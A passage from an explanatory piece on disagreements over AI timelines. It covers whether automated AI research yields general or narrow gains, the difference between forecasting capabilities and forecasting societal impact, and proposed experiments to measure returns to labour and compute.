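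Patel's date for AI to surpass experts in every field also depends on the gains extending beyond AI research. Patel expects a year of automated research to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and expects the gains to be general. If they are narrow, AI could surpass the best AI researchers in 2028 and still be worse than an ordinary manager or video editor for years.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Lifland and colleagues forecast what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on its effect on society. AI could design its own successors in 2028 and still take decades to change hospitals, courts and building sites. The two views conflict directly only if superintelligent AI could overcome the obstacles that slowed the spread of earlier technologies.

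AI companies could narrow the technical part of the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, though less so if AI labour replaced human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.
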